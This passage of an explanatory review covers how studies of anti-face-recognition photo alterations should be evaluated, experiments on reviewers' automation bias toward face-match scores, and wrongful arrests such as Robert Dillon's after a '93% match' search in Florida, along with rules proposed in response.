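The drop in the attack's success rate, in percentage points, varied eightfold across the strengths tested, although the scores always changed by about the same amount. The weakest attack rarely succeeded, so its success rate could hardly fall. The strongest pushed most scores so far below the threshold that a small rise didn't bring them back above it.

The last column is the measure they propose, the paired cosine shift. For each altered photograph, it is

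shift = cosine on the whole photograph − cosine on the aligned face

where both cosines compare the altered photograph with its original. If the cosine is 0.20 on the whole photograph and 0.35 on the aligned face, the shift is −0.15. A negative shift means that the alteration hides the person less well in the aligned pipeline than in the whole-photograph test.

No threshold appears in the formula because the thresholds cancel. Suppose they are 0.30 for whole photographs and 0.27 for aligned faces. The altered photograph is 0.10 below the first and 0.08 above the second, so it has lost 0.18 of its safety margin. An unaltered photograph scores 1 against itself in both pipelines, so its margin changes only by the 0.03 difference between the thresholds. Subtracting that 0.03 leaves 0.15. Any other pair of thresholds would give the same answer, so a reader can use this result without accepting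 the researchers' thresholds.

In the main test, the average shift for MI-FGSM was −0.109 on the four older models and −0.239 on the three newer ones. The average shift for the researchers' own attack was −0.013 on the older models and −0.142 on the newer ones. The shift on one older model, MobileFace, was usually in the opposite direction, and the researchers could explain only about half of that anomaly.

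The shift in score does not measure harm, because harm depends on whether the score crosses the match threshold. At a threshold of 0.30, a rise from 0.20 to 0.35 causes the system to match someone it would have missed, but an equal rise from 0.60 to 0.75 changes nothing because it would have matched that person anyway. Parlayıcı and colleagues acknowledge that a shift can't be converted into an error rate without a threshold and a population. The shift is useful for comparing test methods, but someone deciding whether to trust an alteration still needs the error rates.

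### Results on commercial systems

Commercial services do their own preprocessing, so they provide a check on both laboratory pipelines. The researchers sent about 100 altered photographs to each of two services, and these are the shares that escaped a match:

| Attack | Laboratory, whole photographs | Laboratory, aligned faces | Face++ | Rekognition, threshold 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.0% | 13.0% | 13.1% | 8.0% |
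| The researchers' own attack | 100.0% | 72.0% | 61.6% | 18.0% |

The aligned pipeline predicted the commercial results much better, especially on Face++. It still greatly overestimated how well the second attack would work on Rekognition, probably because Rekognition also uses a different recognition model.

None of 300 pairs of strangers scored above 10 on Rekognition, so any threshold from 10 to 90 was consistent with a false match rate of 1%. Over that range, the success rate of the researchers' own attack went from 7% to 32%. A success rate on a commercial service therefore means little unless the paper also reports the threshold.

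### What to check in an attack study

1. **Pipeline.** Check that the researchers detected, aligned and cropped the altered pictures as a working system would. Results from a second pipeline, which they didn't use to make the attack, are stronger evidence.

2. **Threshold source.** Look for the threshold, the recognition model and the data used to set it. *HYDRO* (2026), a study of a method for disguising faces, prints thresholds for five models at three false accept rates and names the dataset that supplied the pairs. A number copied from an earlier paper needs a new check, even if that paper calculated it correctly.

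3. **Measured false match rate.** The researchers should report how often unaltered pictures of strangers pass the threshold in the pipeline they tested. On Face++, the threshold documented as giving one false match in 1,000 accepted 1.7% of 300 stranger pairs. The rate should also suit the intended use. An FMR of 1% is far too loose for a border gate, and a stricter threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging easier. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by testing impersonation at strict thresholds.

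4. **Reference photographs.** Many researchers compare an altered photograph with its own original, but *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) points out that a real searcher holds a different picture of the person. When Parlayıcı and colleagues used other photographs of 142 people, MI-FGSM's success on aligned faces was about 65%, compared with 37% against the originals. Some of those extra successes may be ordinary misses, so a study should also report how often unaltered photographs fail to match. For searches, the gallery matters too. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) adds 10,000 photographs of other people and counts a success if the right person is missing from the top one or top five results. *Protego* (2025) argues that earlier methods did well partly because their makers assumed easy conditions that rarely occur in practice.

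5. **Commercial systems.** Check whether the researchers tested any, and whether they counted matches. *Flux-Guard* (2026) reports average confidence scores from Face++ and Aliyun for impersonation. An average of 75 could mean that every picture scored 75 and none passed a threshold of 80, or that half scored 95 and passed while the rest scored 55. The date matters as well, because vendors update their models. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, warn that an altered photograph must fool every later model too, and its owner can't change the alteration once someone has copied the picture.

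## How reviewers respond to a confidence score

Many operators rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, including an impersonation that scores 99, but this check has been unreliable in experiments. People shift towards the system's answer, yet they also overrule many of its correct answers. Showing them a score has done little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for excessive reliance on a machine's output.

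### What a "same person" label does to a judgement

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave a paper questionnaire to 376 paid volunteers in Maryland, and left out 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrity faces. The rest rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale, from certain the faces showed different people to certain they showed the same person. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", and were told it came from a computer or another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and half saw the opposite, so half the labels were wrong.

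| Label | True matches accepted | Strangers accepted as a match | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell matching pairs from non-matching ones. The criterion measures how much likeness they require before they answer "same". If z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

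d′ = z(true matches accepted) − z(strangers accepted)

criterion = −½ × [z(true matches accepted) + z(strangers accepted)]

The differences in sensitivity were within the margin of error, but the criterion was clearly lower with a "same person" label than with a "different people" label. The volunteers could still tell the faces apart about equally well, but they accepted a weaker likeness as a match when the label was "same person". Labels attributed to a human had almost the same effect as labels attributed to a computer, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgement.

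The shift was moderate, averaging only 0.39 of a step on the scale, although Howard and colleagues describe it in their abstract as a full step. Volunteers still rejected 75% of the strangers labelled "same person", compared with 81% when there was no label. A 75% catch rate is just above the rate at which System B broke even with System A, but volunteers also rejected 28% of the true matches with that label, which would more than cancel the benefit.

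Telling people to ignore the label doesn't remove its influence. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people did better with correct labels even when told to disregard them. After a round in which every label was correct, participants relied on the labels more and made more mistakes when a label was wrong. A police system that is nearly always right could have the same effect on its reviewers.

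### Overruling right answers and keeping wrong ones

In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) measured how well people matched faces with and without the software. In five online experiments, adults in Britain judged on their own whether each of 84 pairs of faces showed the same person, then judged another 84 pairs with a computer's answer on the screen. The instructions asked them to correct the computer when they thought it was wrong. The recognition model had judged every pair correctly, so the researchers changed some of its answers into errors. In the first four experiments, they changed the answers for the pairs that scored closest to the model's threshold.

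The table gives the share of pairs judged correctly. The effect size is the average gain divided by the standard deviation of individual gains.

| What people saw | People | System alone | People alone | People with system | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 53 | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% | 0.90 |
| Decision and similarity value | 48 | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% | 1.46 |
| Less accurate system, accuracy disclosed | 45 | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% | 1.00 |
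| Less accurate system, accuracy not disclosed | 52 | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% | 0.73 |
| System wrong on easy pairs | 38 | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% | 0.84 |
| System wrong on hard pairs | 47 | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% | 0.92 |

Comparison groups without the software's help didn't improve, so the software made people more accurate. But in every row, the software alone did better than people using it.

In the first experiment, the system made two errors in 84 pairs, while the average participant using it made about 14. At most two of those 14 could have come from accepting the system's errors, so participants must have overruled at least about 12 correct answers on average. That is at least 14% of the system's correct answers, nearly three times the 5% assumed for reviewers checking System B's doubtful results.

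People also left some of the system's errors uncorrected. In the same experiment, their accuracy fell by an average of 15 percentage points when the system wrongly called two strangers the same person, and by five points when it wrongly called two photographs of one person different people. These averages are imprecise because they come from only four pairs of faces.

In their last experiment, Carragher and Hancock gave one group a system whose errors fell on easy pairs, which at least 89% of earlier participants had judged correctly without help. The wrong answers reduced the group's accuracy on those pairs, and the group did no better overall than people whose system made its errors on hard pairs. Carragher and Hancock had expected the group to correct the errors and outperform the system.

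People's accuracy was almost unchanged when they used a system that was right only 54.8% of the time, even when they didn't know how poor it was. They seem to have sensed how good the system was overall without knowing when to trust a particular answer. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) compared people's aided performance with several theoretical ways of combining a person's judgement with a machine's. Their performance was closest to that of the least efficient methods.

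### Showing the score or only the decision

A confidence score could help a reviewer decide which answers to doubt. Carragher and Hancock tested this by showing one group a value from 0 to 1 beside each decision and explaining that 0.50 was the threshold. The system made two errors, both with values within 0.05 of the threshold, closer than any correct answer. Because the system had low confidence in both, a reviewer who used the values well would have checked them first. But the group's improvement did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the decision.

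In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) looked for subtler effects by also asking people how sure they were. The first two of their three experiments had 54 and 56 participants, all living in London. Participants judged 160 pairs of male faces, each once without help and once with the software's output, and answered "definitely", "probably" or "guess" for a match or a mismatch. Only 16 of the pairs showed different people, because few travellers at a real checkpoint carry someone else's passport.

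Participants were equally accurate whether they saw the similarity score or only the decision, but those who saw only the decision became more inclined to answer "match" and were overconfident about difficult pairs. Hiding the score therefore doesn't remove the system's influence, since a reviewer who sees only "match" cannot tell a strong result from a borderline one.

However, the software made no mistakes on these pairs. Participants could have scored 100% by copying its answers, but none did. The experiment shows how a score affects bias and confidence when the software is right, but not whether it helps anyone catch a false match.

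In Kokje and colleagues' third experiment, 75 people in Germany judged 160 pairs of faces with answers from FaceNet, a widely used recognition model. Twelve of those answers were wrong. For half the pairs, participants also saw a similarity percentage. With the percentage, people were more certain of their answers and their accuracy was 1.13% higher. That gain in accuracy came entirely from pairs the software got right. When the software was wrong, accuracy was slightly lower with the percentage, though that difference could be due to chance. Across both displays, people were 29% less accurate when the software was wrong than when it was right.

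The percentages on the wrong answers were mostly near the cut-off, as in Carragher and Hancock's experiment. In both studies, then, low confidence did not noticeably help people find the errors. This weakens the case for preferring low-confidence errors to high-confidence ones, because that case assumes reviewers use the warning. A program can still use the scores to send doubtful cases to review automatically, even if the reviewer then makes poor use of them.

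The two newer studies' findings on confidence seem to conflict, since a score reduced overconfidence in one and increased certainty in the other. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people evaluate a score when it is shown alone, but find a decision more convincing when a score accompanies it. They say Mueller and colleagues' participants saw only the score, but Mueller and colleagues write in their introduction that they planned to show it with the decision, so this explanation may be wrong. The studies also used different faces and proportions of mismatches. Neither study gives an operator good reason to hide the score or to expect reviewers who see it to catch more errors.

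### Random scores in a simulated police search

All the experiments described so far used pairs of faces, but Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested candidate lists in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*. They asked 149 American adults, recruited online, to act as examiners in two robbery investigations. Each case had a surveillance image of a suspect from a real investigation and three candidates that face recognition had supposedly found. The researchers had chosen the candidates from public photographs of similar-looking people, so any identification was almost certainly wrong.

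In one case, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated each candidate's similarity to the suspect from 1 to 7 and then chose one candidate or "none of them".

| Score shown | Average similarity rating | Share of identifications |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The scores clearly affected which face people rated as most like the suspect, accounting for about 10% of the relevant variation in the ratings (partial η² = 0.10). They had no detectable effect on whom people identified. The 110 people who chose a candidate split almost evenly among the candidates. With so few people, the true share for the candidate with the top score could be anywhere from about 26% to 43%, so a modest effect is still possible.

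Two features of the design limit what the ratings show. According to the paper, the first face on the page always had the score of 98 and the last always had 84, so the order of the faces may have caused some of the effect. Every participant also saw scores, so the study can't show whether scores make people more likely to accuse someone, even though 74% of participants did.

The other case tested biographical details instead of scores. One candidate had supposedly committed similar crimes, another had been in prison at the time of the robbery, and the third had served in the Coast Guard. Of the 84 people who identified someone, 51.2% chose the man linked to similar crimes, 26.2% the man who had been in prison and 22.6% the man from the Coast Guard (Cramér's V = 0.38, where 0 means no association). This study's evidence of more misidentifications therefore comes from the suggestion of guilt,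 not from the confidence scores. It is also uncertain whether the details changed how similar the faces looked, because the overall effect on similarity ratings narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058).

The journal's published reviews of the paper criticize its handling of inattentive participants. Stewart and Kukucka had planned to exclude anyone who made more than one mistake on a six-item attention check, but only 21 of the 149 passed, so they kept everyone. One reviewer said that this risked adding noise and undermined confidence in the results, and another asked them to check whether the exclusions mattered. Stewart and Kukucka argue that inattention usually weakens such effects. That is a reasonable defence of the effect on ratings, but inattention also makes the lack of an effect on identifications less informative, since people who barely noticed the scores couldn't have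 acted on them.

The reviewers also objected that each participant did each task only once and that the right person was never on the list. Most participants were white, and the faces were all white in the score task but all Black in the biography task. Comparing the two tasks therefore can't show that biographies influence people more than scores do.

### Trained examiners and police work

Most participants in these experiments were untrained members of the public who faced no consequences for a mistake. Forensic examiners compare faces feature by feature and may take weeks over a case. One of the journal's reviewers cites evidence that they are more cautious than untrained people and make fewer high-confidence errors. Their caution should protect some innocent people, but it doesn't show that examiners can disregard a score. Stewart and Kukucka know of only one study that directly compared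 how susceptible experts and novices are to bias. It concerned crime scenes rather than faces, and misleading information affected experienced investigators as much as students.

Working with faces every day is not the same as forensic training. Carragher and Hancock describe an experiment by White, Dunn and colleagues in which commercial software selected the eight most similar faces from a database of millions of images. Participants found the right person in only 45% of the searches where that person was on the list, and correctly rejected all eight faces in 45% of the searches where the person was absent. Both the students and the passport officers, who used face recognition in their daily work, were wrong more than half the time.

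Some police users have less training than the word "examiner" suggests. Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that found only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed training in it. Across seven federal agencies, untrained staff had run nearly 60,000 searches.

Police images can also be much worse than laboratory ones. In *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), people's accuracy was 50.7% when the eyes were ten pixels apart and 35.9% at five pixels, at or below chance. Their confidence was still 77% and 70.7%. A reviewer who is sure that two blurred faces match may therefore be making another confident error, and an operator who records that judgment as independent confirmation would overstate the evidence.

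False matches may also be rarer in real use than in most experiments, and people can miss things they seldom see. Mueller and colleagues cite a study in which people missed nearly half of the mismatched pairs when 10% of all pairs were mismatched, compared with a quarter when 50% were. Kokje and colleagues tested this with 78 people who were shown software answers. They found no significant effect on accuracy, although people leaned towards "match" when mismatches were rare. Their two low-mismatch conditions contained only four and two mismatched pairs, too few to rule out an effect.

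On the other hand, an investigator can take more time than an online participant and look for other evidence. Serious consequences might also make people more careful. The laboratory catch rates may therefore not apply to a police force, so a force that relies on human review should measure its own by inserting searches with known answers into its reviewers' ordinary work.

### Which review procedures have been tested

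Stewart and Kukucka recommend that examiners record a judgement before they see the software's score. They could revise it afterwards, but the record would show the change. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested versions of this in three experiments. In two, participants could ask for the software's decision or its similarity rating. In the third, they first judged the pair alone and saw the software's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw the advice immediately. Recording the first judgement may still be worthwhile, because it lets a supervisor or a court see what the examiner thought before the software could influence that judgement.

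A program could also combine the software's score with the examiner's judgement, each produced without access to the other. Carragher and Hancock suggest weighting each by its past accuracy. *Individual differences in fusing the face identification decisions of humans and machines* models such combinations using answers from 27 forensic examiners, 32 students and 14 other people. It notes that combining judgements can help or harm, depending on who is paired. An examiner who often makes the same mistakes as the software would add little.

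Stewart and Kukucka also recommend hiding the scores and shuffling the candidates, but they didn't test either. The best evidence on order comes from an experiment they describe, in which researchers secretly randomized the lists that a search system had returned for fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print came first and judged it a match more often, whether or not it was right. This shows that position can bias experts, but not how many false matches shuffling would prevent in face searches. Shuffling could also make reviewers miss some true matches, since the software's first candidate is often the right one, and the experiment doesn't show how many.

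Another proposal is to add a second examiner who doesn't know the first one's conclusion. None of these face experiments tested this, but Howard and colleagues' results support withholding the first conclusion, because a label from a human biased volunteers as much as one from a computer. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) studied a different procedure, showing people a second opinion beside the AI's recommendation, in AI-assisted decisions generally. People who always saw the second opinion relied less on bad advice but also rejected more good advice.

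Some agencies might prefer words such as "possible match" to a percentage, but none of the experiments here compared the two for face recognition output. Words can bias people too, as Howard and colleagues' "same person" labels did. *Decision-making framing in facial image comparison* (Baker and Bindemann, 2025) found that rewording the answer options had no effect on people's decisions, but that is different from rewording the system's result. An agency that wants to replace "98%" with "possible match" would need to test both on the same set of true and false matches.

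Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding to the candidate list people who couldn't have committed the crime, such as someone who died before it happened. If a reviewer chose one of them, the agency would know that the identification was wrong. This is also untested in face recognition, but unlike the other proposals, it would let an agency keep count of some of its reviewers' errors in real cases.

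## How a "93% match" led to a wrongful arrest

In August 2024, a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman, at his home in Fort Myers, Florida. Dillon was accused of trying to lure a child from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles away, in a town he says he had never visited. A face search had led the police to him, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Dillon sued in June 2026, and the ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026) describes each step from the search to the arrest. Most of what follows comes from the complaint, which presents his side, and the defendants may contest it.

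### The photographs and the search

Late on 2 November 2023, a man in the restaurant repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning, an officer watched the surveillance video and photographed the computer screen with his phone. Dillon's lawyers believe that police used these photographs for the face search instead of exporting a still from the video. The man's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera, and photographing a screen adds glare and loses detail. Poor images can raise the scores of strangers as well as lower the scores of true matches. A US forensic standards body recommends 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, with 64 suitable only in ideal conditions. The lawyers allege that the pictures fell short but give no measurement.

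The Jacksonville Beach investigator sent the pictures to nearby agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through FACES, a system the Pinellas County sheriff operates for police across Florida. In 2022, FACES held over 38.5 million images, including mugshots and driving licence photographs.

At this point, the score could show only that the software rated Dillon's stored photograph as similar to the man on the screen. It couldn't show that the man was in the database. Dillon's lawyers don't say how often strangers score 93 on this system. If one in a million comparisons between strangers scored 93 or higher, a search of 38.5 million photographs would return about 38 strangers on average.

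### How the score became a "match"

On 15 December, the sergeant emailed the result to the investigator, whose notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers quote the notes, not the email, so the sergeant's exact words are uncertain.

That phrase overstated what the search could show. "Match" suggests the two pictures show the same man, and "93%" looks like the chance that they do, but a similarity score isn't a probability. The lawyers allege that the sergeant didn't say how many candidates the search had returned, what the others had scored or how poor the pictures were. If the next candidate had scored 92, the investigator would have had at least two leads with similar scores.

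Jacksonville Beach police had a written policy that FACES results are "strictly investigative leads" and that officers must make their own identification before acting. The investigator phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon remembers him saying that he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the surveillance video and was convinced they showed the same man. The investigator was judging the same likeness as the software and already knew its result, and experiments show that such knowledge influences people's judgement.

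Dillon denied everything and said he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Checking the video for the scar might have ruled him out, but the investigator allegedly never did.

### Why the line-up did not confirm the match

In January 2024, an officer showed the restaurant's manager six photographs, one of Dillon and five of other people. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". The face search had already made her more likely to choose him, so her choice was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be.

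If a face search returns the wrong man, he usually resembles the culprit. Police then choose the other five photographs in the lineup, called fillers, for their resemblance to this suspect, so the fillers tend to look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who remembers the culprit correctly may therefore choose the innocent man because he is the closest of the six.

The effect is easier to see with invented numbers. Suppose a witness picks the culprit from a line-up 60% of the time. If the culprit is absent, she still picks someone 60% of the time. An innocent suspect who looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do then has a 10% chance of being picked. This might be a man whom police found through a bank card. If a face search found him instead, his likeness to the culprit might raise that chance to 50%. Suppose also that, before the line-up, there is a 10% chance that the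 suspect is the culprit:

| | Found through a bank card | Found through a face search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being picked if he is the culprit | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of being picked if he is innocent | 10% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio of being picked | 6 | 1.2 |
| Probability that he is the culprit after one witness picks him | 40% | 12% |
| Probability after two witnesses pick him | 80% | 14% |

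The real chance that a witness will pick a lookalike from a line-up is unknown and will vary, partly because software can rate two faces as similar when people would easily tell them apart. The ACLU of Florida counts 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States after incorrect face search results, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a line-up. These cases don't show how often line-ups fail, because police are less likely to arrest a lookalike whom the witness rejects, and the case is then less likely to become known.

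Dillon's lawyers also object that the manager didn't see or hear everything the man did with the girl. That objection is weaker, because the manager said she had seen him in the restaurant several times, which should have made her better than most witnesses at recognising him. A more serious problem was that the officer showed her the photographs one at a time and then all together, which let her compare them with each other instead of with her memory. Police never showed the girl any photographs.

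### The warrant and the arrest

The investigator also asked for records from number-plate cameras. No camera in the county had recorded either of Dillon's vehicles from the day before the incident to the day after. This was only weak evidence of innocence, because he could have travelled in someone else's car, but it didn't depend on what he looked like.

Police had ways to find the man without relying on his face. He seems to have ordered his food online or through an app, which could have left a phone number, an email address or a payment record. The investigator allegedly never asked for the order records, looked at video of earlier visits or checked where Dillon's phone had been. The case was then inactive for six months until the investigator applied for a warrant on 31 July 2024.

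This table compares what he knew by then with what the lawyers say he told the judge:

| Evidence | Depends on appearance? | Pointed to Dillon? | In the application? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manager's choice in the line-up | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number-plate search | No | No | No |
| Manager's statement that the man was a regular customer | No | No | No |
| Dillon's home more than 300 miles away | No | No | No |
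| Dillon's statement that he had never been to the town | No | No | No |

Both pieces of evidence against Dillon depended on the same likeness. The warrant application presented them as agreeing, and the judge signed the warrant the next day.

The manager's remark about a regular customer should have changed how the investigator read the score. A regular at a restaurant probably lives or works nearby, so a man living 300 miles away is much less likely to be the culprit than a local man with the same score. The judge couldn't take this into account without knowing about the remark or where Dillon lived.

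The deputy who arrested Dillon on 26 August told him the investigation was "all Jacksonville". Dillon spent the night in jail. To get out, he borrowed money and pledged the title to his truck. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), his lawyer had given prosecutors evidence that he was at work on the day of the incident. His lawyers say that he couldn't work for about a month after the arrest and that his mugshot stayed online after the case ended.

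### The official replies and the lawsuit

The Pinellas sheriff's office, which runs the database, denies responsibility. According to Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest*, the office argues in its response to the lawsuit that results are never "matches", that police must investigate independently, and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to find probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. The office calls the case "a people problem" and says it has an agreement requiring Jacksonville Beach to have its officers trained before they use the system.

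Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, made a similar point before the lawsuit. He said that if anyone offered a face search hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. His office has since declined to discuss the lawsuit, according to Action News Jax's *Southwest Florida man sues Jacksonville police after AI-error leads to arrest*. Jacksonville Beach police said they send all warrant requests to the state attorney, who decides whether to go ahead.

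Both sheriffs are right that a search result is only a lead, and the investigator's own department had told him so in writing. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) also blames police for treating candidates as probable cause. But a sergeant in Waters's office allegedly reported a "93% match" to the investigator without including any warning. The training agreement might not have prevented this, because the investigator didn't run the search himself.

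Dillon is suing the city, both sheriffs, the investigator and the sergeant in federal court. He wants damages and changes to police policy, according to the ACLU's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*. The latest reported step in the case is the Pinellas response.

### A lower score and a doubtful one

Police also arrested Jalil Richardson after a face match, reportedly with a lower score. In April 2025, a man in Jacksonville reported that he had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone he met in a supermarket car park. A face search of surveillance footage led the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office to Richardson, who lived about 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina. His wife says officers told the family that he was an "85% match", according to Action News Jax's *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail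 After Florida Cops Arrested Him* reports that he spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and 53 in Jacksonville. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026, after time records showed that he had been at work in North Carolina. He says he lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

In a statement printed in Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case*, the sheriff's office denied that the face search had decided the matter. It said the buyer and his brother had each spent about 30 minutes with the seller and picked Richardson from a line-up. Prosecutors said the 85% match and the two identifications were enough for probable cause.

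Identifications by two witnesses who had spent half an hour with the seller would normally be strong evidence, but if Richardson looked like the seller, the same likeness could have misled them both. In the last row of the invented example, which shows this kind of case, a second identification raises the probability only from 12% to 14%. The sheriff's office also described the similarity score as "a probability rating" of how similar the patterns in two photographs are, which makes the number easy to misread.

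In 2015, Jacksonville detectives investigating a $50 crack cocaine deal ran a poor photograph through the face recognition system FACES. According to the ACLU of Florida, the algorithm gave Willie Lynch a low confidence score, but an analyst sent his photograph and criminal history to the detectives and named him as the likely culprit. She later testified that she didn't understand how the algorithm worked. The detectives conceded that they had never received the photographs of the other possible matches.

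Lynch maintained that the match was false, but the complaint doesn't establish that it was, so the case can't count as a confirmed error made with low confidence. It does show that low confidence may fail to protect a suspect, because the analyst apparently gave a recommendation instead of reporting the doubt, and left out other candidates who might have prompted questions.

### What the count of known cases can show

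The figure of 15 dates from June 2026 and, according to Reason, covers arrests since 2019. Dillon's complaint names 14 people mistakenly arrested in several states during that period, including him and Richardson. The ACLU of Florida says that in all these cases, a witness or officer endorsed the software's candidate and police then made an arrest without meaningful independent evidence.

The number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because cases can take years to become public. Randal Quran Reid's arrest became public after about two months, but Kimberlee Williams's took nearly five years. Eight of the 14 named cases became public in 2025 or 2026, although two of those eight arrests were made in 2021. The recent rise in reports therefore doesn't show that wrongful arrests are becoming more common, and some arrests from the past two years may not be public yet.

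Other cases may never come to light. Defendants may not learn that police used a face search, and some may plead guilty to avoid a trial. Courts can also order police to erase the record of a wrongful arrest, which protects the person but makes the case harder to find. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another man wrongly arrested by Jacksonville officers, whose case a judge had ordered expunged. His case involved faulty use of face recognition, but police can also misuse a search result that identifies the right face, so the case can't simply be added to the 15.

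The count also can't be turned into an error rate. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, but nobody has published how many searches American police run in total or how many lead to an arrest. Pinellas allegedly doesn't track what happens after a FACES search. Dividing 15 by an estimated number of searches would give a misleadingly small figure, because it would count every unreported mistake as a success.

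The count also doesn't show whether face searches cause more wrongful arrests than they prevent. Witnesses also pick innocent people when police use no software, and a correct search result can clear someone police wrongly suspect. Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that most of those wrongly arrested are people of colour, and that Black people are the largest group. That is a reason for concern, but to compare the risk between groups, we would need to know how many people from each group appear in searches.

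### Rules on arrests after a match

Detroit and Indiana prohibit police from arresting someone based only on a face search result and a photo line-up, according to the ACLU of Florida. Detroit police made three of the known wrongful arrests, all based only on those two pieces of evidence. The lawyers say the warrant application for Dillon also relied mainly on these. A similar rule in Florida would have required the investigator to find more evidence, and the order records or phone location data could have shown that Dillon was the wrong man.

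Such a rule is stricter than the Jacksonville Beach policy, which only told officers not to act on the search result alone. An officer could believe that a line-up satisfied that policy, and Dillon's lawyers argue that this happened. But even the stricter rule may not prevent a wrongful arrest if police can satisfy it with weak extra evidence, such as an old conviction or a similar height. Requiring evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect's appearance, such as a payment or a phone record, would address the problem more directly.

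At least 20 jurisdictions, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont, have banned police use of face recognition, and Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts and Montana restrict it. Schwartz also thinks police shouldn't use it at all. Dillon accepts it as one tool among others but says it can't replace police work.

Any rule short of a ban is hard to enforce if judges don't know a face recognition search took place. In August 2025, a deputy arrested Beau Burgess after a FACES search by Orlando police wrongly linked him to thefts at a theme park. The Orlando officer allegedly left the search out of the warrant application, so the judge couldn't know that the line-up had been built around the software's candidate.
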